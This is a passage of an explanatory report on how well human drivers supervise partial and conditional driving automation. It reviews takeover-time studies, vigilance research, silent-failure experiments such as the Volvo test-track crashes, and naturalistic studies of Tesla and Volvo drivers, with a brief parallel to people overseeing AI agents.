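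Researchers do not agree on when a takeover is complete. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 papers and listed ten definitions of the end of takeover time. One required the driver to turn the wheel by a quarter of a degree and another by ten degrees. A hand settling on the wheel may turn it slightly, so a study with a low threshold can record a takeover before the driver has decided what to do.

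### Why the average misleads

Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a few take far longer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that takeover times in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In a University of Southampton statement about that experiment, Stanton said that designers must accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median.

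Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 3.61 seconds across the conditions in which drivers held a device. A rough calculation shows how many drivers might take much longer. Suppose that individual times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for quantities that cannot be negative and have a long upper tail, with this mean and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About 3% of drivers would then take longer than 7 seconds, and about 0.3% would take longer than 10 seconds, the usual window under UN rules.

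The standard deviation is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues report a similar figure, 1.46 seconds, but it measures variation between the averages of different conditions, not between individual drivers. Measurements listed by Liang and colleagues suggest that the true spread may be larger. In one experiment without urgency, younger drivers who had been reading also averaged 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79. With that standard deviation, the same calculation gives 5% of drivers taking more than 7 seconds and 0.8% taking more than 10. The older drivers in that experiment averaged 4.33 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.84, which gives about 8% and 1.2%.

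Drivers also need some of the time budget for the manoeuvre. At 120 km/h, a car braking firmly needs 80 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.4 seconds without braking. A driver with a 7-second budget must therefore start braking within 4.6 seconds. Under the original assumptions, about a fifth of drivers would brake too late to stop before the hazard, compared with about 2% with a 10-second budget.

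These percentages probably overstate the danger in an emergency, because people hurry when they see one and may steer around the hazard instead of stopping. They may understate the danger for drivers who are asleep, drunk or deeply absorbed in something, since few experiments include such people. In either case, twice the average takeover time is too short for a substantial share of drivers.

Liang and colleagues found that experimenters recommended time budgets, the time between a request to take over and the hazard, of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these were 6.0 seconds longer than the takeover time, which averaged 2.65 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, instead of giving everyone the same warning. This would help a driver with a laptop on their knees, provided the car can predict the delay and detect the hazard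 early enough. They also expect very long budgets to have drawbacks, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. They hypothesize that outcomes improve and then slowly worsen as the budget grows, and they want researchers to test this.

### Whether a task can keep drivers alert

A driver with nothing to do may become drowsy, which researchers call passive fatigue. This risk is the main argument for permitting some secondary tasks, and Jarosch and colleagues describe three relevant experiments. In the first, some drivers played a quiz during 15 minutes of automated driving while others had no task. Drowsiness rose among those without a task and stayed low among the quiz players, but the two groups took over equally well.

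The other two experiments compared a quiz with a monotonous monitoring task. After 25 minutes, takeover times did not differ. After 50 minutes, the drivers doing the monitoring task first braked after 2.33 seconds on average, compared with 1.71 seconds for the quiz players. Four of the monitoring drivers hit the obstacle, as did two of the quiz players. There were too few collisions to prove much, but the delay of 0.62 seconds is about twice what a hands-free visual task adds in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

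A suitable task may therefore do more good than harm on a long drive. Short experiments miss this benefit because they measure the delay from switching tasks but not the drowsiness that builds up over an hour. The case is weaker for handheld tasks, which add more than a second to the takeover time. The monotonous task may also have been more tiring than looking out of the window, in which case the quiz helped less than the comparison suggests.

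A task interesting enough to keep a driver awake can also be hard to put down. In another experiment, researchers paid drivers for each text they finished typing on a mounted tablet, and timed the takeover requests for when a text was nearly complete. Drivers carried on with about 70% of the texts and took over with only one hand on the wheel. A car can prevent this by blanking the screen when it issues the request, and doing so also made drivers react faster. This works only if the car controls the screen, which is another reason to prefer built-in displays to phones and books.

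Drivers may also take over faster when they choose their own task. In one study, drivers who chose their task took over in 2.4 seconds in a critical situation, while drivers assigned the same kind of task took 3.0 seconds. People who can choose may adjust what they do to how safe they feel, whereas many experiments require or reward constant attention to the task. Laboratory results could therefore exaggerate the harm from tasks that drivers would pick for themselves.

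None of this justifies giving a Level 2 driver a film to watch, since the car may fail without issuing a request.

### From the laboratory to the road

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. People may respond more slowly in a simulator because they know they cannot be hurt. Jarosch and colleagues cite one comparison in which drivers facing a critical situation took about equally long in a simulator and on a test track, and another in which drivers in non-urgent situations took over faster in real traffic than in a simulator. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. Differences in drivers and situations may explain much of the gap between this and the simulator average.

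Simple simulators can underestimate takeover times and crash rates. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) grouped 36 studies by their experimental conditions. Takeover times and crash rates were lower in simpler experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers no secondary task. A manufacturer could therefore get reassuring results by choosing an easy test.

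Participants also expect to take over, so they probably do better than drivers would in everyday use. The owner of a reliable car might go weeks without a request and then get one while absorbed in an email. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over nine times, always between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation had started. *When Context Dominates* (2026), which varies the type of hazard and the driver's mental load, also has each participant take over several times. Most of the studies analysed by Zhang and colleagues tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers were a second faster the second time.

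Finally, the participants are often younger than ordinary drivers, and nearly always sober and rested. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, their average age was 28. Age may matter less than it seems, since Zhang and colleagues found that it had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't need to. Alcohol and fatigue are more serious gaps, and Zhang and colleagues name both as possible influences that their analysis left out.

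## Experiments on noticing a failure without a warning

A takeover request alerts the driver to a problem. In a silent failure, the driver has to notice the problem unaided, so tests of takeover requests cannot measure how often people would miss such a failure or how late they would act. Psychologists began to study this kind of monitoring during the Second World War. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council review, describes how British aircrew searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for blips. Despite long training and good reason to try hard, the observers missed more blips the longer they watched.

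### Mackworth's clock test

The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved around a blank dial one small step per second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice the usual distance, and participants had to press a key when they saw this. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly.

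Later experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. The vigilance decrement can therefore set in during an ordinary commute. The loss is partial, though, and Mackworth's participants still caught most of the jumps at the end.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. One explanation is underload, meaning that watching is so dull that people become less alert. Another is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. A third is that people's minds wander.

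A busier display sometimes helps observers keep detecting signals, but not always, which suggests that dullness is not the whole problem. When observers monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once, their detection barely declined over several hours, although it was far from perfect throughout. But in another experiment, with three displays, the decline began with the first signal.

Other findings support the view that monitoring depletes attention. People detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if signals make up the same share of all events. The decline in detection over time also disappears when hundreds of practice trials have made the task automatic. In a 40-minute simulated drive with partial automation, people noticed fewer hazards as time passed and when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported a high workload and stress. Mind-wandering is consistent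 with either boredom or depletion, since a bored person has attention to spare for other thoughts and a tired person may struggle to keep them out.

Some of the decline may have nothing to do with attention. Someone who sees an ambiguous movement must decide whether to report it, and signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell signals from non-signals. The measure of ability is:

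d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose an observer at first reports 84% of signals and wrongly reports 16% of non-signals, which gives a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. An hour later, the observer reports 69% of signals and 7% of non-signals, so d′ is still 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2. The observer can tell signals from non-signals as well as before but wants more evidence before reporting one.

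According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decrement often occurs because people want more evidence before they respond, perhaps because they learn how rare the signals are. Their ability to detect signals seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events. Wanting more evidence is sensible if most apparent signals are false, since a driver who braked for every shadow would endanger the cars behind. But waiting for it also delays the driver's response to a real failure.

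### When failures are rare

People miss a larger share of signals when the signals are rare, even if they are actively searching. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that resembled baggage screening, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Per 1,000 images, that is 35 misses with common targets and 3 with rare ones. Had the miss rate stayed at 7%, participants would have missed fewer than one of the rare targets, so the higher miss rate cancelled much of the benefit of rarity, as in the earlier calculation for more reliable cars.

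Later experiments found that letting people correct their last answer removes some of these errors, which suggests that searchers get into the habit of answering "no" too quickly. A driver who fails to brake for a stationary lorry has little chance to correct the mistake. Car failures also occur in far fewer than one in 100 looks at the road, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 hours is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

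### Constant and changing reliability

Mackworth's participants had no machine to help them. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a study of how people watch for the failures of a machine that does most of the detecting. Forty people took part in a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about a version with 24 people.

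Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while an automated system checked four dials for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every 10 minutes. When the system detected one, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

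For half of the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every 10-minute block for some of these participants and 9 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. After the fourth block, participants with changing reliability caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Those with constant reliability caught far fewer, and the gap grew over the experiment. In the 1993 study, the gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

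Participants whose automation had constant reliability did about equally badly whether it missed two malfunctions per block or seven. Frequent failures were therefore not enough to keep them watching, although these subgroups were too small to rule out a modest difference. The 1992 report explains this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who meet a device in a routine setting may form a fixed view of it and stop questioning it. Automation that keeps changing gives them a reason to reconsider. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, participants used to constant reliability improved but did not catch up with the others.

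The effect depended on people having other work to do. When the dials were the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. An earlier experiment with a simulated air traffic control display also found no evidence that computer assistance made people less alert or worse at detecting problems. In the 1992 version, the experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, and to supervise the automation as well. Participants therefore neglected the dials partly because of their instructions, which supports Moray and Inagaki's warning against blaming the operator for every missed signal.

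*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. A meta-analysis of 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar fields found that more automation improves routine performance but leaves operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when something fails.

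An experiment at a Swedish test track showed that a Level 2 driver would not reliably catch failures even if the car kept them from doing anything else, despite what the single-task result might suggest.

### Drivers who hit an object in plain view

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 Volvo employees in a car that steered, braked and kept its distance from a lead vehicle almost perfectly. After 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, the lead vehicle swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

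In the first experiment, 30 drivers had instructions to supervise the car but received no reminders and little information about its limits. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, so nobody crashed. Only six drivers steered to avoid the obstacle, and just one of those did so before the car began to brake.

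For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. They received clearer instructions and reminders to watch the road, and some also received reminders to hold the wheel.

| Instructions | Reminders | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| 30-minute class | Eyes on road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| 30-minute class | Eyes on road and hands on wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

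In all, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Most had attended the class between a day and two weeks before the drive, and it had included a video showing that the car might not detect objects in the lane. The reminders had made drivers look at the road more than in the first experiment, and none of the first 16 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds. In the group with hands-on-wheel reminders, seven of the nine drivers who crashed had been holding the wheel shortly before.

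Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same 76 drives from video. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead vehicle about three seconds later, and reappeared when the car was about 60 metres away. A car braking firmly from 70 km/h needs 27 metres to stop, so the driver had about 1.7 seconds to start braking. The driver could also steer around the obstacle, because the track had no other traffic. This was enough time for a driver who was ready to act, but probably not for one who waited to see what the car would do.

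Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the automation to act, although the instructions had said otherwise. One driver told the researchers, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." On a seven-point scale, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. Only drivers with high trust crashed.

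Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but wrongly predicted what the car would do. But the drivers rated their trust in the car after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may cite trust as an excuse. Some may also have looked at the obstacle without seeing it. About half of those who crashed said they had not noticed it when it first came into view, although they were facing it. The video gives some support to Victor and colleagues' explanation, because drivers who crashed were slower at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to braking, and some never touched the wheel.

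In the experiment with classroom training, drivers who crashed were still more likely to have looked away from the road. Of those who crashed, 38% glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not. A separate analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found low visual attention during the preceding half hour in 70% of the drivers who crashed. The experiment shows that some drivers crash despite watching the road, but not that watching the road is unimportant.

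The 28% figure should not be applied to ordinary traffic. With only 76 drivers, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Nobody drove the route manually for comparison, researchers sat in the car throughout, and a few drivers said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. On the other hand, the drivers had used the automation for only half an hour, while an owner may form the same mistaken expectation over months of trouble-free driving.

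### Later experiments on silent failures

Holding the wheel made no measurable difference in the Volvo experiments, but it made a large difference in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better…?* (Hussain, Large and Harvey, 2025). When the system failed without a warning, drivers with their hands on the wheel took 3.7 seconds on average to start steering, and drivers with their hands off took 8.5 seconds. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the lane boundary.

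The type of failure may explain the different results. A driver can see a car drifting out of its lane, and one who is holding the wheel may also feel the drift and can correct it with a small movement. In the Volvo experiments, the car held its lane perfectly as it approached the obstacle, so drivers could not feel a problem through the wheel. Holding the wheel may therefore help with steering failures but do little for a driver who believes the car has detected an obstacle.

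Drivers can also be late to act when they know that the automation will not help. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, had 48 people drive through a simulated town at 30 mph, both manually and with hands-off automation. The researchers told them that the system could not detect hazards at all. Eye tracking showed that drivers looked at dangerous pedestrians and cars equally early in both conditions, but they acted later when the automation was on:

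| Hazard | Manual driving | Hands-off automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | −0.58 s | +0.39 s | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | +0.02 s | +0.66 s | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across | −1.64 s | −0.59 s | 1.05 s |

A negative time means the driver acted before the hazard materialised, for example before the pedestrian stepped into the road. A car at 30 mph travels about 13 metres in one second. With the automation on, drivers were also less likely to respond to pedestrians who walked towards the road and then stopped at the edge.

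Complacency probably doesn't explain the delay, since the drivers met a hazard or possible hazard about once a minute and had no reason to trust the car. Some of the delay may have come from moving their hands and feet back to the controls. Manual drivers can also respond to a doubtful situation by slowing slightly, whereas drivers using automation have to decide whether to override it.

Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier 40-minute experiment in which drivers pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard. Overall, drivers did about as well with partial automation as when driving manually, but their performance declined more steeply over time with automation. Pressing a button tests only whether people notice a hazard, and the later experiment suggests that acting on one can be harder.

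*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which drivers braked later when automation failed without a warning than in manual driving, and responded more slowly and strayed further from the lane if they were doing another task. Researchers have reproduced late braking with models in which a driver accumulates evidence of danger, such as the growing image of the car ahead, and brakes once that evidence reaches a threshold. The models fit drivers who use automation if the evidence builds up more slowly, or if the driver subtracts the evidence they expect the car to deal with.

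### What this means for the overseer's duty

A driver who is looking at a phone cannot see a stationary car that the automation has missed, so a driver has to watch the road to catch most silent failures. The driver must also realise that their own car is not going to respond, and then decide to override it. A rule that requires a Level 2 driver to watch the road therefore ensures only that the driver has a chance to notice the problem.

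The same gap affects an overseer who checks at intervals, because someone who believes the machine is handling a situation correctly may draw the same wrong conclusion at every check. A programmer who reads an AI agent's code without suspecting a silent defect can make this kind of mistake even while looking at the faulty line.

Letting a driver look away, as Level 3 automation does, is safe only if failures that the driver would have to notice without a warning are extremely rare or the car can handle them without help. Requiring the driver to look up every few seconds would not be an adequate substitute, because the driver would have little time to work out what the car had missed.

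### Ways to help people notice

The class in the Volvo experiments did not reliably prevent crashes, which suggests that instruction alone is not enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* similarly concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's faulty advice or to overlook problems that it does not flag.

Showing people failures may work better than describing them. The group with changing reliability in the flight simulation caught most failures, apparently because they kept seeing the automation get worse. But one failure does not protect people for long. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag. Six of the 16 drivers did not correct the drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*,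 found that trust in a simulated Level 3 car fell immediately after a failure but recovered fully. Drivers monitored the car more when the failure began and less as soon as it ended.

Staged failures would therefore have to recur, and they should probably resemble real ones. A simulator can provide them safely, but making a car drift out of its lane on a public road would create the danger that the staged failures are meant to prevent.

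Test signals are easier to insert where the overseer works at a screen. Airport security systems do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. One reason to add test signals is that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In the task used by Wolfe and colleagues, misses fell from 30% to 7% as the share of images with targets rose from 1% to 50%. Several experiments described in *Vigilance and Target Detection* also found that people who trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals were rare. However, people who expect more signals may raise more false alarms, and they may learn to spot the tests without getting better at spotting unfamiliar failures.

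Rest breaks address the decline over time. Mackworth found that detection did not deteriorate when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. A control room can arrange such shifts, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents. A driver alone in a car has nobody to hand over to, and may still expect the car to brake even after resting.

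Another approach is to make silent failures visible, in line with Bainbridge's advice that machines should fail obviously. Wang and colleagues tested this in a simulator with 48 drivers, each of whom faced six silent failures. Depending on the group, a windscreen display showed boxes around the objects the car had detected, the car's planned path, both, or neither. Drivers could spot a failure when a pedestrian had no box or the planned path ran through a pedestrian. The boxes did most to improve drivers' awareness of the situation, which was linked to better takeovers. The planned path did most to increase trust, a doubtful benefit given what happened at the Volvo test track. Drivers also still have to watch for a rare signal, in this case a missing box.

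Overseers can also stay active by doing part of the work. In a separate experiment with the flight simulation, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues alternated 10-minute periods of manual and automated control. Participants showed no lasting loss of performance when they returned to manual control. But when the researchers planted small errors in the automated task, participants reported only 25% to 50% of them, depending on the task. Regular practice may preserve skill without ensuring that people notice failures.

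In shared steering control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel together, so the driver never stops steering. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared it with a system that yields completely when the driver applies enough force. In every automated trial, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and gave no warning, so the 24 drivers had to steer away. They felt less understood by the automation when it pushed against them harder. They said that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control, while subtle guidance that matched their intentions increased it. The experiment studied how drivers experience control, so it doesn't show whether shared steering prevents more crashes.

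The roles can also be reversed, so that the automation monitors the human. De Winter and others at Delft tested such a design with 91 people in a simulator. The human drives while an eye-tracking camera checks for distraction, and the automation takes control only when needed. The car does not announce that it has taken control, which is meant to stop drivers from relying on it. The driver has no machine to supervise but gives up most of the convenience of automation.

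## How drivers behave when automation is on

The drivers at the Volvo test track had used the automation for only half an hour, with researchers in the car. To learn what people do over weeks of ordinary use, researchers fit cars with cameras and let people drive as they normally would. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) calls this naturalistic driving. In an on-road experiment, an experimenter rides along and asks the driver to do particular things at particular times.

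The MIT cameras filmed the driver's face, the cabin and the road ahead, while other sensors recorded the car's position and movements. By late 2017 the study had covered 122 drivers and 511,638 miles. Some drivers borrowed a car from MIT for a month, and others had the equipment in their own cars for over a year. In studies like this, software or trained analysts label the video to show where the driver is looking, where their hands are and what else they are doing.

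Video of people's everyday driving shows things a simulator cannot, such as how someone behaves on their twentieth commute with a real phone in reach and real traffic around them. It is weaker evidence about causes, because drivers choose when to turn the automation on. If they turn it on when the road is quiet or when they want to answer a message, phone use will be more common with automation on even if automation never leads anyone to pick up a phone. Drivers also know they are on camera and may behave better than usual.

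The video also does not always show where the driver is looking. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) could not tell in about a third of the episodes they studied, for reasons such as darkness or sunglasses. These studies are therefore least informative about driving at night, when people are more likely to be sleepy.

### Where drivers look

Drivers look away from the road and mirrors more when partial automation is on. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half in real cars and half in simulators. It found a medium-sized shift in gaze, about half a standard deviation. The shift did not differ significantly between real roads and simulators, and there was no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

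The evidence that drivers do more secondary tasks is weaker. The overall increase was 0.28 standard deviations, but it came mostly from three simulator samples, where the increase was 0.76. In the seven real-road samples, the increase was 0.11 and could have been due to chance. Studies with null results also seem to be missing from the literature. However, Vasta and Biondi note that in most of the road studies, researchers were watching the drivers or restricting their phone use, which could have hidden a real increase.

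Drivers' mental workload was about the same with and without automation, which is evidence against the idea that partial automation frees up attention that drivers can safely spend elsewhere. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around to avoid boredom, so that their total workload stays near a level they find comfortable.

Long glances matter more than the total time spent looking away, since a driver who often looks away briefly can still catch most hazards. For *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. When they used Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, their single glances away from the road and their longest periods of looking mostly away were both longer. According to Vasta and Biondi's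 summary, their average time with eyes off the road did not change. Automation seems to have lengthened these drivers' unusually long lapses without reducing their average attention.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examined 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical highway driving. While Autopilot was still on, 22% of their glances down or at the centre console for reasons unrelated to driving lasted more than two seconds. The US road safety agency uses two seconds as a limit for single glances in its guidelines on in-car devices, which it wrote for manual driving. The study also found that drivers made fewer driving-related glances away from the road ahead, and did not look at the road for longer after a long glance away.

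A two-second glance would leave time to stop for the lorry in the earlier example, where the limit was about three and a half seconds. It would be too long if the car ahead braked hard at close range.

In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, drivers looked down and at the centre console more as soon as they turned Autopilot on, and hands-free driving increased by 32%. The vigilance decrement cannot explain this immediate change, because the drivers had not had time to tire. They were probably acting on a view of the system formed on earlier trips.

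### How behaviour changes over a month

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied how drivers' disengagement changed as they used automation. Their 2021 paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. At first, drivers were about as likely to be disengaged with automation as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged with Volvo's Pilot Assist as they had been at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

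Only ten people drove the Volvo in that study, so the researchers added two more groups. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Safety Research* in 2025) analysed 29 drivers around Boston. The table shows how much of their time on limited-access roads, such as motorways, they spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects.

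| Group and period | Driving manually | With Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they were less careful. The evidence for this reversal is thin, because Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the last two weeks. Its 24.7% therefore amounts to about nine minutes of activity among ten people, and a single long activity, such as eating breakfast, could have changed the result.

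Group C, which provides much more data, shows a different pattern. From the start, its drivers were busy with something else about a third of the time, twice as often as when they drove manually. By then, Volvo had updated the software so that the steering cut out less often, and the researchers had changed the training to emphasise the system's benefits. These drivers also spent more time on the motorway. Any of these differences could explain why they relaxed sooner.

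Drivers can also be busy without looking away from the road. The analysts used footage from a camera above the drivers to code what they did with their hands, and the count for group C includes pressing buttons on the steering wheel and just holding a phone. Across all its driving, the group held a phone 9% of the time but typed on or otherwise manipulated one only 0.5% of the time.

Vasta and Biondi describe two other studies in which only drivers who already knew partial automation did more secondary tasks when it was on. Experience doesn't affect everyone the same way, though. Drivers in the Boston trial used automation slightly less in its second half, and some may have decided they did not like it.

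### The case that drivers stay vigilant

The best-known contrary evidence comes from the MIT project. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues, examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and found 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. Several people reviewed each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and in every case they judged that the driver had.

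Fridman and colleagues used the term "functional vigilance" to mean that a driver notices the signals that matter and knows when to take back control, even if they sometimes look away. In *MIT Study*, a summary posted on the news site Slashdot, Rei reports that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of situations and reacted promptly in another 4.5%. The remaining situations were classified as "other".

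This tests oversight more directly than counting glances does, because a driver who checks a phone on an empty road and looks up well before a junction has still supervised the car adequately. With zero failures in 8,729 situations, the true failure rate is probably below one in 2,900, if the situations are independent and the sample is fair.

Both conditions are doubtful. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, Edward Niedermeyer objects that MIT recruited Tesla owners through forums and social networks. They may be enthusiasts, and some may own Tesla shares, either of which would give them a reason to drive well on camera. MIT had also checked the driving records of participants who borrowed cars and trained them more than a dealer would. Niedermeyer discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that this may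 affect his view, but his objections don't depend on his neutrality.

The reviewers' judgement of what counted as a timely response was also subjective. They looked for tricky situations only around disengagements, so they would have missed any episode where a driver failed to notice a hazard and Autopilot stayed on, perhaps because the other car swerved.

The absence of crashes in the data is also not very informative. The drivers covered about 323,000 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8%) on Autopilot. American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every half a million miles, so even drivers paying an ordinary amount of attention would probably have had none.

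Tricky situations arose about once every 13 miles on Autopilot, so these drivers were often reminded of its limits. Fridman and colleagues suggested that Autopilot's flaws might have helped keep drivers vigilant, and acknowledged that vigilance might decline over longer periods. Their result is therefore hard to apply to a car that needs help once in several thousand miles.

The MIT result is consistent with the studies of glances. Reagan and colleagues point out that drivers tend to start a task when they see no threat, but that the longer they look away, the more likely they are to miss one. Choosing quiet moments helps with hazards that a driver can anticipate, such as a junction, but not with a stationary lorry that appears from behind the car in front.

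Some drivers are still closing on the vehicle ahead when they take over from the automation. The more recent *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, and this happened in 2,031 of them. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision, assuming neither vehicle changed speed, was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision was shortest on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The recordings do not show the driver, so it is unclear whether inattention was the reason for the shrinking gaps, and they leave out hazards to which nobody responded.

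### Whether the inattention shows up in crashes

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2024 that partial automation did not lower crash rates beyond what crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, already achieve. Reagan and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation than without it.

If crash statistics show no benefit from automation, drivers may still have become less attentive, because crashes caused by the extra distraction could cancel out those the automation prevents. Suppose a distracted driver is three times as likely to crash as an attentive one (an invented figure). Group C was busy 15.2% of the time when driving manually in the first two weeks, and 31.8% of the time with Pilot Assist. If all of that counted as distraction, the increase alone would raise the crash rate by about 25%. The automation would have to prevent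 a fifth of the resulting crashes to bring the rate back to its manual level.

Crash rates with automation on and off are also hard to compare fairly. Suppose a car has one crash per million miles on motorways and three on other roads, whether or not the automation is on. An owner who uses automation on motorways and drives manually everywhere else will appear three times as safe with it on, although it has no effect on the crash rate.

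Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing all crashes of cars that have the system with all crashes of similar cars that don't. But people who pay for the system may differ from other drivers in age, income or caution, and the comparison dilutes any effect because the system is usually off. In the Boston trial, Pilot Assist was on for 23% of the time on limited-access roads, which carry about a third of American traffic. At that rate, it would be on for about 8% of all driving. If it halved the crash rate while in use, total crashes would fall by only about 4%, assuming crashes were spread evenly across all driving. A study would need very many crashes to detect a change that small in either direction.

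### Whether drivers stay within an allowance

Volvo's and Tesla's systems both required hands on the wheel, but how well drivers followed this rule varied widely. In the Boston trial, the share of time group A spent with both hands off the wheel while using Pilot Assist rose from 0.5% to 6.2%, whereas group B almost never let go.

Drivers learn what they can get away with, as Mueller and colleagues found when they lent a Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation and followed them for a month. When the car sensed no force on the steering wheel for a while, it showed a silent reminder. If the driver did nothing, it added sounds and finally slowed down. In the fourth week, drivers got 26% more silent reminders per mile than in the first, but 64% fewer that escalated.

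The number of reminders is an imperfect measure because the car often failed to detect a hand resting on the wheel, but the video shows the same trend. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week and 43% in the fourth. As the month went on, they also spent more time looking away and doing other things in the seconds around the alerts. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the car alerted them.

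These drivers broke the manual's rules but mostly avoided the car's penalties. Four of the 14, however, ignored the warnings until the car locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip, and one of them did so 12 times.

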